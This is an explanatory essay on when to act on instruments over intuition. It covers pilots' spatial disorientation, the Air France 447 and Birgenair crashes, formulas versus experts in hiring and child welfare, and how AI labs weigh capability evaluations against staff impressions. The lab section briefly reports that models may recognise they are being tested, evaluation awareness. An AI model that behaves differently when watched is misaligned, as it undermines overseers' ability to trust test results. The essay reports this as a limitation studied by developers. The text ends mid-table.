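# When to Trust Instruments over Intuition about AI Risk

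## What does it mean to dismiss a correct warning?

A dismissed warning is a correct warning that people notice but do not act on. Pilots, nurses, plant operators and drivers have all made this mistake, often because nothing around them felt wrong. The opposite mistake, following a machine that is wrong, is better known and is called automation bias. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have written about both mistakes for decades. AI companies now face the same problem, because a new model's test results may conflict with their managers' own experience of it.

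In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into a white trailer that the system had failed to distinguish from a bright sky, killing the driver. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the driver had ignored multiple alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Nobody can know what he felt, but Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, had tried the system in the weeks before the crash and wrote in an email that he became "so comfortable under Autopilot" that he missed his exits while busy with messages and calls. To feel that comfortable is to judge the system safe, which would have been a poor judgement on the day of the crash. The alerts were correct because the car needed an attentive driver and did not have one.

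### Readings and feelings

An instrument, in the broad sense, is any fixed method for turning a state of the world into a reading. Examples include the attitude indicator that shows a pilot whether the wings are level, the score a hospital computes from a patient's pulse and breathing, and a test of what an AI model can do. An instrument doesn't have to be a machine, since a nurse can work out the hospital score with a chart and a pencil.

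Intuition, also called the felt sense, is a judgement that arrives as a feeling or impression, without explicit calculation. It may rest on years of experience and on cues the person could not list, or on very little, and the person may feel much the same in both cases.

A warning reading indicates that a hazard is present or that some quantity has passed a limit, and a reassuring reading indicates the opposite. An alarm that stays quiet counts as a reassuring reading, even if no one thinks of it that way. Either kind of reading can be wrong. A false alarm is a warning when there is no hazard, and a miss is silence when there is one.

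A reading and a feeling can therefore conflict in two ways, and either side can be right in each.

| Conflict | If the reading is right | If the feeling is right |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument warns and people feel fine | The hazard is real. People who do nothing have dismissed a correct warning. | The warning is a false alarm. People who carry on come to no harm. |
| The instrument reassures and people feel uneasy | There is no hazard. People who act on their unease pay for a needless precaution. | The instrument has missed the hazard. People who let the reading settle the matter run into it. |

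When an instrument and a person's intuition conflict, the person does not yet know which is right. Others can conclude that a correct warning was dismissed only later, once the hazard has shown itself. Accident reports are therefore a lopsided source of lessons, because they include the correct warnings that people ignored but leave out the many false alarms that people ignored without harm. For the same reason, an override, a decision to act against what the instrument indicates, is not good or bad in itself. Some dismissed warnings involve no override, as when a driver who is thinking about something else lets an alert chime without deciding to ignore it.

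Deferring to a warning carries different risks from deferring to a reassurance, even when both come from the same instrument. People who defer to a warning usually slow down, check again or postpone a launch, so they lose some time if the warning was false. People who defer to a reassurance go ahead, and if the instrument missed a hazard, nobody is looking for it when it occurs.

This difference in harm favours listening to warnings, but it depends on what "acting on the warning" involves. The UK Post Office had a faulty accounting system that raised false alarms about money missing from local branches. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the organisation believed the system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted. Rechecking the accounts would have done little harm compared with bringing ruinous criminal charges.

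A warning also gives people something specific to examine, whereas a reassuring reading covers only the hazards that the instrument measures. If the Tesla driver had kept both hands on the wheel, for example, the alerts would have stopped, but the trailer would still have been across the road.

The strength of the evidence an alarm provides depends heavily on where its designer set the trigger point. An alarm with a low trigger point catches nearly every hazard but also goes off for many harmless events, so its warnings are fairly weak evidence of a hazard and its silence is strong evidence that there is none. A high trigger point has the reverse effect. How far we should trust an instrument therefore depends on whether it is warning or silent.

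### The dismissed warning among the known errors

Much of the later literature uses terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it.

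Dismissing a correct warning is a form of disuse, but disuse also includes cases where nobody ignores an alarm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as the common cause of disuse. They argue that false alarms often occur because the people who set the alarm did not consider the base rate, which is how common the hazard is before anyone takes a reading. If the hazard is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, describes how one frequently false alert could lead controllers to ignore other alerts that have the same sound. An operator who then ignores a correct alarm is reacting to a problem that began with a design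 decision. Parasuraman and Riley make the same connection more generally, writing that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

Automation bias is a form of misuse. Kahn and colleagues define it as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, and they describe two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect directions from the automation. The Post Office prosecutions fit this description. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. In Lee and See's account, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made this type of error when they did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

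To an outside observer, an error of omission and a dismissed warning look the same, because in both cases a hazard develops and nobody acts. But they need different remedies, since a crew that carried on despite an alarm already had a working detector, while a crew that heard nothing needs a better one or the habit of checking for itself.

The driver in the Tesla crash trusted the automation too much and also responded too little to its warnings. Kahn and colleagues present the crash as a case of automation bias. That is a fair description of the failure to notice the trailer, since the driver relied on the system to watch the road and it did not detect the trailer. But the driver also disregarded repeated correct alerts on the same drive.

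*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) summarises earlier research as finding that operators often under-use automated aids and also over-rely on them. General advice to "trust the instruments more" is therefore of limited help, because it would lead people to dismiss fewer correct warnings but also to act on more incorrect ones.

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Joachim Meyer, 2004) offers more precise terms. In Meyer's example, a simplified cockpit system alerts the pilot to ice in the carburetor, which can make the engine fail. Compliance is acting when the alert comes on. Reliance is taking its silence to mean that all is well and attending to other things. Someone who dismisses a correct warning fails to comply, but can still rely on the system completely. Drivers in McNeill's frame of mind would presumably have said they trusted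 the car if asked.

Meyer's distinction matters in practice because false alarms and misses wear away different things. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), tested the consequences with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a moving cursor on target, a stand-in for flying, while a traffic display alerted them to aircraft that it predicted would come within three miles. In its basic two-state form, the alerting system was right in 60 of 80 encounters in both of their experiments. What changed was the kind of mistake it made:

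| | Neutral setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| Alerts that were correct | 36 of 46 | 42 of 58 |
| Silences that were correct | 24 of 34 | 18 of 22 |

Under the cautious setting, the share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value) fell from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%. As expected, the pilots complied less when the system was more prone to false alerts. Yet they did better at the flying task and told conflicts from harmless traffic more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that the higher rate of false alarms can be justified, because systems that miss things appear to be harmful.

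The result is limited evidence because the first experiment had twelve participants and more than half of the encounters were real conflicts, a far higher proportion than any pilot meets in the air. At a realistic base rate, false alarms would outnumber true ones. Still, the study shows that lower compliance is not always a bad sign. Wickens and Colcombe had expected that slower responses might make detection more accurate, and a pilot who takes a few seconds to look before responding has still acted on the warning rather than dismissed it.

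Earlier experiments suggest that when an aid's reliability falls below roughly 75%, people may keep relying on it even though they would do better to ignore it. Since people can keep using a poor instrument as well as reject a good one, we can't tell from their behaviour alone which kind they have.

### What decision makers at an AI lab see

A pilot reads a few dials that engineers have checked against what they measure. The people who decide whether to release an AI model have more evidence, but it is less orderly, and the tests in it are often less trustworthy than the pilot's dials. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about its process to serve as an example.

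A capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous or strategically important, is the closest equivalent to a dial. The red line on that dial is roughly a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, review or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could fully substitute for the company's entire research staff at competitive cost.

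The results are published in two kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card describes a developer's tests of one model, and Anthropic issues one with each release. A risk report assesses the risk from all of Anthropic's models, and the policy requires one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its own limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, may be more common than the company believes.

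Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, reports mixed evidence. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. The company took these warning signs as support for the view that the model may have crossed the weapons threshold for people with basic training, and applied the protections it already used for earlier models.

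A version of the model without the usual safeguards took a test of running online influence campaigns and scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The test used simulated people as targets, and it appeared to be saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer shows how capable they are. The score alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic interpreted the result sensibly or dismissed a correct warning.

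The same system card reports how outside experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The scale is fixed, but each rating is a person's impression, so it lies somewhere between an instrument and an intuition.

Staff and testers also form impressions of the model by working with it. Some of these are made public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. Impressions also enter the safety case. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

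Under the Anthropic policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

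## Why are pilots taught to disbelieve their own bodies?

Pilots learn to disbelieve their sense of balance because it cannot detect a slow or steady turn. Duran's *Spatial Disorientation*, a short guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines spatial disorientation as a mistaken sense of one's position and motion relative to the earth's surface. On a clear day the error seldom matters, since up to 90% of a pilot's orientation comes from the eyes and the horizon is visible. In cloud, the pilot cannot see the horizon and must rely on bodily sensations or the instruments, which can conflict completely.

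### How the inner ear goes wrong

Each inner ear contains three fluid-filled loops, the semicircular canals, which lie roughly at right angles to one another and so cover rotation in every direction. When the head starts to turn, the canal wall turns with it, but the fluid lags behind and bends a small flap of jelly. Nerve cells under the flap respond to the bend, and the person feels a turn. The canals therefore detect changes in rotation and not rotation itself. In cloud, this can lead a pilot through the following steps:

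1. A gust or a slight imbalance lowers the left wing. Duran puts the canals' threshold at about 2 degrees per second, and the pilot feels nothing if the roll is gentler than that.
2. The aircraft settles into a steady left turn. Even if the pilot felt the turn begin, the fluid catches up with the canal wall within 10 to 20 seconds, the flap straightens and the sensation fades. The pilot feels level.
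3. The pilot notices the bank on the instruments and levels the wings. The canals stop turning but the fluid keeps moving, which bends the flap the other way. The aircraft is now flying straight, and the pilot feels a turn to the right.
4. The pilot banks left again to cancel the false turn. This feels like level flight.
5. In a bank, part of the wings' lift points sideways, so less of it holds the aircraft up. The nose drops and the speed builds. The pilot pulls back on the controls to stop the descent, but pulling back in a bank tightens the turn, the nose drops further, and the pilot pulls harder.

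Pilots call an unnoticed, tightening, descending turn a graveyard spiral. A pilot can't feel the turn through muscles and joints, because a balanced turn presses the body straight down into the seat, just as level flight does.

Acceleration produces a different illusion. Other organs in the inner ear, the otoliths, sense gravity through the weight of tiny crystals, and respond the same way to a backward tilt of the head and to forward acceleration. A pilot who accelerates at a fifth of the force of gravity can feel the nose rise by about 11 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 0.2) when it has not moved. If this happens just after take-off on a dark night, the natural response is to push the nose down, towards the ground.

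Pilots can't overcome either error through concentration or experience. They can get better at judging a landing by eye because the view contains information they can learn to use. But in a long, steady turn, the canals send no signal that a pilot could learn to read.

### Twenty pilots in 1954

*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954) measured how long pilots without instrument training could keep control when they couldn't see out. The foundation of a US pilots' association paid for the study because it wanted a simple course that would teach such pilots to get out of cloud alive. The 20 volunteers were aged 19 to 60, and none had ever flown on instruments, even in practice.

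Each volunteer flew a Beechcraft Bonanza, a light single-engine aircraft, with an instructor in the next seat. Amber plastic covered the windows and the volunteer wore blue goggles, which together hid the world outside but left the panel dimly visible. The researchers also covered three instruments, including the artificial horizon (also called the attitude indicator). The volunteers could still see their airspeed, altitude and compass heading, and a needle that showed whether the aircraft was turning.

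A trial ended when the pilot stalled, banked past 45 degrees, exceeded normal fast cruising speed, or obviously lost height or direction for a prolonged period. All 20 pilots met one of these conditions. Nineteen entered a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up until the aircraft was about to stall. On average, they lost control after 178 seconds. The quickest took 20 seconds and the slowest eight minutes, and seven lasted little more than a minute.

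The volunteers then learned to keep the turn needle centred with the rudder pedals, take their hands off the control yoke, lower the wheels, and set the power and trim to positions marked in advance. Once the aircraft had settled, they used the compass to turn gently back the way they had come. After an average of about two hours of simulated instrument flying, each volunteer attempted the whole task three times. They succeeded in 59 of the 60 attempts. In the failed attempt, the pilot forgot to reset the power and sank to about 100 feet above the ground before the instructor spoke up.

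Bryan and colleagues considered letting go of the yoke the hardest step psychologically. At the end of the course they invited the pilots to try their own ideas, and two tried to smooth the aircraft's swings by hand. Their corrections came at the wrong moments and made the swings worse, and both soon let go again.

The figure of 178 seconds comes from a deliberately harsh test. The researchers chose the aircraft in which their drill was hardest to perform, loaded it as tail-heavy as the rules allowed, and hid its best instrument. The study also had no comparison group, and its final test covered exactly what the course had taught.

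The experiment also does not show how many of the pilots dismissed a correct reading. The turn needle was in view throughout, but a pilot who has never learned to use it may not look at it. Only a pilot who notices the turn can dismiss the warning, and Bryan and colleagues describe real accidents in which pilots either do not notice the turn or notice it and fail to correct it, usually because of vertigo.

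### What disorientation costs now

The most recent US figures are for general aviation, which is civil flying outside the airlines. *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025) found 367 fatal accidents involving disorientation between 2003 and 2021, which killed 741 people. Of all the disorientation accidents it found, 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of general aviation accidents overall.

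Some of that gap may come from how investigators work. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may attribute an accident to disorientation more readily when no pilot survived to be interviewed. Pilots who became disoriented and recovered do not appear in the accident records.

In 161 of the fatal accidents, the pilot had planned to fly by sight and went into cloud or poor visibility. Of these pilots, 127 had no instrument rating, the licence to fly without outside references. Many knew about the weather before they took off.

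Disorientation played a part in 15.6% of fatal general aviation accidents in the early 1970s, 13.2% from 1976 to 1992, and 7.4% from 2003 to 2021. But the share rose within that last period, from 84 of 1,583 fatal accidents in the first five years to 118 of 1,075 in the last five. Baumgartner and colleagues think education probably explains the long decline, but they did not test this, and the later rise is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

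Disorientation causes accidents in airliners too. In a 2020 study summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, Newman and Rupert counted 94 such accidents in transport aircraft from 1980 to 2015, with a slight upward trend. They had no worldwide count of flights, so they could not tell whether the risk per flight had risen or fallen.

### What training can change

In January 2026 the FAA advised operators to give pilots more training in disorientation, partly in response to a fatal helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, in 2020. Its voluntary guidance, *Spatial Disorientation (SD) Training for Pilots*, recommends classroom teaching on how the senses fail, then practice in a simulator or aircraft, and regular refreshers.

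The practical part of the training often starts with a trainee sitting in a rotating chair, eyes closed, while an instructor turns it at a steady speed. After a while the trainee feels the chair stop, although it is still turning. When it does stop, the trainee feels it start turning in the opposite direction. Pilots who have been through this know first-hand that they can be quite sure of a motion that is not happening.

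Trainees then learn to scan the instruments, moving their eyes around the panel in a regular pattern and checking each reading against the others. Staring at one dial is dangerous even when the dial is right. Bryan and colleagues describe a type of accident they call the roller coaster, in which a pilot chases the airspeed indicator and altimeter through steeper and steeper climbs and dives, usually until the aircraft breaks up. Both instruments lag behind the aircraft's movements, so their readings can match the top of a climb when the nose is already pointing down.

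To practise recovering from unusual attitudes, the trainee looks away while the instructor puts the aircraft into a steep bank or an extreme climb or dive, then recovers by instruments alone. In a spiral, the trainee has to level the wings before raising the nose, because pulling up first tightens the turn. Trainees also prepare for instrument failure through partial-panel flying, in which the instructor covers the attitude indicator and the trainee works out the aircraft's attitude from the remaining instruments, much as the Illinois volunteers had to.

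None of this removes the illusion. Duran tells pilots to follow the instruments until the false sensations fade, and to hand the controls to another pilot if they can. A well-trained pilot may therefore fly straight for some time while feeling that the plane is turning.

Experiments confirm that the illusion remains strong even when pilots can see good instruments. *Spatial Disorientation Impact on the Precise Approach in Simulated Flight* (Boril, Smrz and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 19 final-year Czech student military pilots flew landing approaches in a moving simulator. On some flights the simulator produced the false sense of turning described above. On others it produced the Coriolis illusion, a sudden tumbling sensation caused by moving the head during a turn. The researchers triggered this illusion by having the pilot check a setting low in the left corner of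 the cockpit.

Although the instruments were correct throughout, the pilots strayed further from the approach path during an illusion, and furthest during the Coriolis illusion. The effect lasted about three minutes. The sample was small and some flights are missing from the data, but the result fits what instructors see. The US business aviation association NBAA (2026) quotes a trainer whose students sometimes fight hard to recover and fail, even when they know something is coming.

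There is less evidence that training prevents accidents. In *Spatial disorientation scenarios for the AW159 helicopter within a synthetic training environment*, Bushby and Gaydos (2023) found that 68% of aircrew became disoriented at some point during simulated flights. They describe their results as limited evidence in favour of such training. NATO sets requirements for disorientation training, yet military researchers report that disorientation accident rates have changed little over time, despite better technology.

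Flat accident rates suggest that telling pilots about an illusion, and even letting them feel it, leaves much of the danger in place. They do not show that training is useless, because no air force has stopped training its pilots, so there is no untrained group for comparison. Pilots may also have used better equipment to fly in worse conditions. The case for following the instruments rests on the physiology and on the many flights that pilots complete through cloud every day by reading the panel, not on how well the training works.

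### When the instruments fail

Instruments do break, and a pilot who trusted a broken one completely could fly a sound aircraft into the sea. The best-known recent case, the crash of an Air France Airbus A330 on 1 June 2009, is more complicated. The aircraft hit the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

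The accident did begin with an instrument failure. Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's finding that ice crystals had probably obstructed the probes, making the measured airspeeds inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The captain was on a rest break, and two copilots were at the controls.

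The procedure for unreliable airspeed is essentially to hold a known nose angle and power setting until the readings recover. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the copilots recognised the problem but did not carry out the checklist. The copilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed.

A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A330 measures this angle, called the angle of attack, with vanes that are separate from the pitot probes. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning came on, and this time it was correct. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up.

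By then the original fault had largely cleared. The speed on the left display had been wrong for 29 seconds, and the standby display had disagreed with it for a little less than a minute. Both were correct again for most of the time the stall warning sounded, but the crew could not easily be sure of that.

About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the captain came back to the cockpit. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, even though the stall had deepened. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* reproduces the BEA's explanation that when the measured speed is below 60 knots, the aircraft's systems treat the angle of attack as invalid and disregard it. The aircraft was now falling at such a steep angle to the air that the probes measured almost no forward speed.

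Shortly afterwards the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The measured speed rose, the angle-of-attack reading became valid again and the stall warning came back on. A crew that took silence as a good sign would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake and that the harmful action that had silenced the alarm was right. Nobody knows whether these pilots reasoned that way. The aircraft fell for about three and a half minutes, at times by 10,000 feet a minute, while the altimeter showed it losing height.

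The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that the crew either thought the stall warnings were spurious, a common reason for ignoring a correct alarm, or took the shaking of the airframe as a sign of flying too fast. AVweb notes that an A330 shakes this way only when approaching a stall. The shaking the pilots felt was therefore good evidence that the warning was right. Pilots have reason to distrust their sense of balance in cloud, but that doesn't justify disregarding every other physical sensation.

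Trust in a faulty instrument played a larger part in the loss of Birgenair Flight 301, a Boeing 757 that crashed off the Dominican Republic in February 1996, killing all 189 people on board. An insect nest had probably blocked the pitot tube that supplied the captain's airspeed indicator. The captain noticed during the take-off run that the indicator was not working, but took off anyway.

During the climb, the indicator seemed to start working again. An airspeed indicator compares the pressure in the pitot tube with the pressure of the still air outside. Because air was trapped in the tube, the pressure there stayed the same while the outside pressure fell with height, so the indicated speed rose regardless of the aircraft's actual speed. The autopilot used the captain's reading and raised the nose to slow an aircraft that was already losing speed. The same false reading set off an overspeed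 warning.

Meanwhile the copilot's indicator showed a much lower speed, and it was falling. Then the control column began to shake, which is the 757's stall warning. The probable cause, according to the Dominican investigators, was the crew's failure to recognise that warning and recover from the stall.

The Air France crew did not act on a correct warning. Neither did the Birgenair crew, who had also been misled by a false reading. Telling them to trust their instruments would not have helped, because the instruments disagreed, and their feelings could not have shown which one was right. They could have identified the faulty indicator by comparing the captain's with the copilot's and the standby.

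The original Boeing 737 MAX software had a similar weakness. An automatic system that could push the nose down used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, without checking it against the other. False readings triggered the system in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The FAA advises disoriented pilots to trust their instruments and also to check that several instruments agree. These instructions are compatible because pilots check each instrument against other instruments. A pilot who suspects the attitude indicator is wrong looks at the turn needle, the compass and the altimeter rather than relying on the feeling of being level.

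### Four conditions for following the reading

Four features of instrument flight make it reasonable for a pilot to act on a reading that contradicts a strong feeling. Many tests of AI models have fewer of these features, so their results deserve less deference.

*A pilot's sense of balance is known to miss the hazard.* A pilot feels level both in level flight and in a long, steady bank, so the feeling can't distinguish the two, even though a strong feeling that all is well ordinarily counts as some evidence. Physiologists can explain why the two feel the same, and any pilot can confirm it in a rotating chair. The fact that people are sometimes wrong wouldn't be enough reason to trust instruments over the feeling, since instruments are sometimes wrong too.

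*The reading measures the hazard directly.* The danger in a spiral is the bank, which the attitude indicator displays using a gyroscope that keeps its orientation while the aircraft rolls around it. An airspeed indicator is less direct because it converts a difference in pressure into a speed, and the Birgenair captain's indicator went wrong at that step. The A330's vanes measured the angle of attack directly, but the pilots had only an on-off alarm and no display of the angle.

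*There are independent instruments to compare.* Instruments that agree may share a fault, so counting them is not enough. On the Birgenair flight, the overspeed warning seemed to confirm the captain's airspeed indicator, but both depended on the same blocked tube. The A330 had several pitot probes, but the same ice crystals could block them all. Its attitude indicator was a better check because it did not depend on the probes.

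Pilots get quick feedback when they trust an instrument. If a pilot follows the attitude indicator and levels the wings, the compass and altimeter steady within seconds. If the indicator is wrong, the other instruments' readings will soon conflict with it, usually with time left to try something else. Pilots also practice these corrections many times in training and see the result each time. On Air France 447, the feedback was quick but misleading, because the stall warning stopped below 60 knots while the aircraft was still stalled.

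## When does a formula judge better than an expert?

A formula is an instrument too, since it turns the facts of a case into a prediction by a fixed method. Unlike a pilot's inner ear, which can't learn to detect a steady turn, psychologists and hiring managers can learn from their cases. Researchers therefore have to compare the experts' track records with the formula's to find out which predicts better.

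### Meehl's comparison

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, began the debate with a 1954 book that compared clinical with statistical prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the facts, usually with weights drawn from past cases with known outcomes. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Meehl made the question central to applied psychology and defended it against critics who thought it was not a real problem.

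Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, most of them about clinical psychologists who predicted outcomes such as academic success, recidivism or violence. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case.

Meehl asked how best to combine facts, not who should gather them. A formula can use human impressions as inputs if someone records them the same way each time. In one early study of psychiatric patients, the inputs were rather vague impressions of the sort clinicians normally relied on, and the formula still did better than the staff.

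In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies that compared the accuracy of experts and formulas. Most of the studies came from psychology and medicine, and the researchers left out predictions about non-human events such as the weather and horse races. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the expert in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Their advantage was especially large for outcomes as different as throat infections, suicide attempts, college grades and job turnover.

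The formula did at least as well as the expert in 94% of the studies. But nearly half of them were ties, so in many settings an expert who ignored the formula would have lost little accuracy.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula for each clinician that imitated the weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Since each formula contained no medical knowledge that its clinician lacked, its advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time.

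Most of the tasks in these studies provided only weak clues, and the formulas were often wrong too. The experts did not overlook some obvious sign that the formulas included.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it. We should ignore the 90% and predict that the professor will stay home.

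This is a good reason to override the formula because the fact is easy to verify, it almost determines the outcome, and the formula left it out. Experts' reasons for an exception rarely meet all three conditions. For example, an interviewer may sense that an applicant is unusually determined, but that impression is hard to check and may have little to do with how long the applicant stays in the job. Meehl and two colleagues later argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their corrections are wrong more often than right.

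An expert who reverses a formula's answers to yes-or-no questions improves the score only if more than half of those answers were wrong. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 questions right and an expert reverses 20 of its answers. If the expert picks them at random, about 16 were right and 4 were wrong, so the score falls to about 68. To break even, 10 of the 20 reversed answers must have been wrong. The expert therefore has to find a set of cases in which the formula is wrong 50% of the time, although it is wrong only 20% of the time overall. This gets harder as the formula gets more accurate.

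Experts see too many exceptions to a formula partly because every case has some unusual detail, and a detail that fits a good story feels important. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on the coherence of their information rather than its quality. Experts also rarely learn which exceptions were mistakes. For example, a manager who turns down a high-scoring applicant never sees that person do the job.

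### When managers overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied exceptions of this kind at 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem because the median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

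Locations began using the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hiring with and without it. They found that workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. They then looked at 445 managers and counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. To be fair to managers who had few green applicants to choose from, they divided each count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made.

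Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test hired workers who left sooner. Each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate went with job tenures that were 6–7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

The researchers checked whether the green applicants these managers passed over were unusually weak by looking at applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Greens stayed only about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small for the study to measure reliably. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, since exceptions showed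 no clear link with output per hour in the firms that recorded it.

The firms did not assign managers at random to follow or ignore the test. The data also do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned down an offer. The result concerns simple, solitary work and managers who did not generally supervise the people they hired. Within those limits, it is good evidence that the managers' exceptions did more harm than good on average, though some managers may have had sound reasons for theirs.

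### When child-welfare workers resisted wrong scores

The opposite happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a computer tool that uses official records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it flagged the case as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

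The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed some wrong information into the scores, often zeros where there should have been a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether a case received the flag.

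The workers did use the tool. Their choices moved closer to its scores after it arrived, although they still investigated about 45% of cases. They also departed from it more often when it was wrong, investigating 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the underscored ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, so the social workers who visited the underscored families often agreed that they needed help.

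De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original information was a key reason. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new staff might not do as well. Because the study looked at past decisions, it could not test either explanation.

The hiring managers weighed their own impressions against a test that was working normally, whereas the call workers could see facts that a malfunctioning scoring tool had missed. A history of abuse that the computer has recorded as zero is close to a real broken-leg case. The study of the call workers does not show that they would have beaten the formula when it had the right inputs, because it defines an error as a gap between the score shown and the score the tool should have produced.

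Even so, the workers investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged cases. They seem to have corrected individual scores without realising the tool was faulty. Organisations that want staff to catch such errors need to give them the underlying records and a way to report patterns of odd scores.

### What happens when people have the final say

Hundreds of experiments have compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In most of the earlier ones, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so those experiments also tested how well people decide when to override the AI.

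*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, does the same for generative AI, which produces text or images. Both papers report differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. A positive g means that people and AI together did better than the alternative.

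| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

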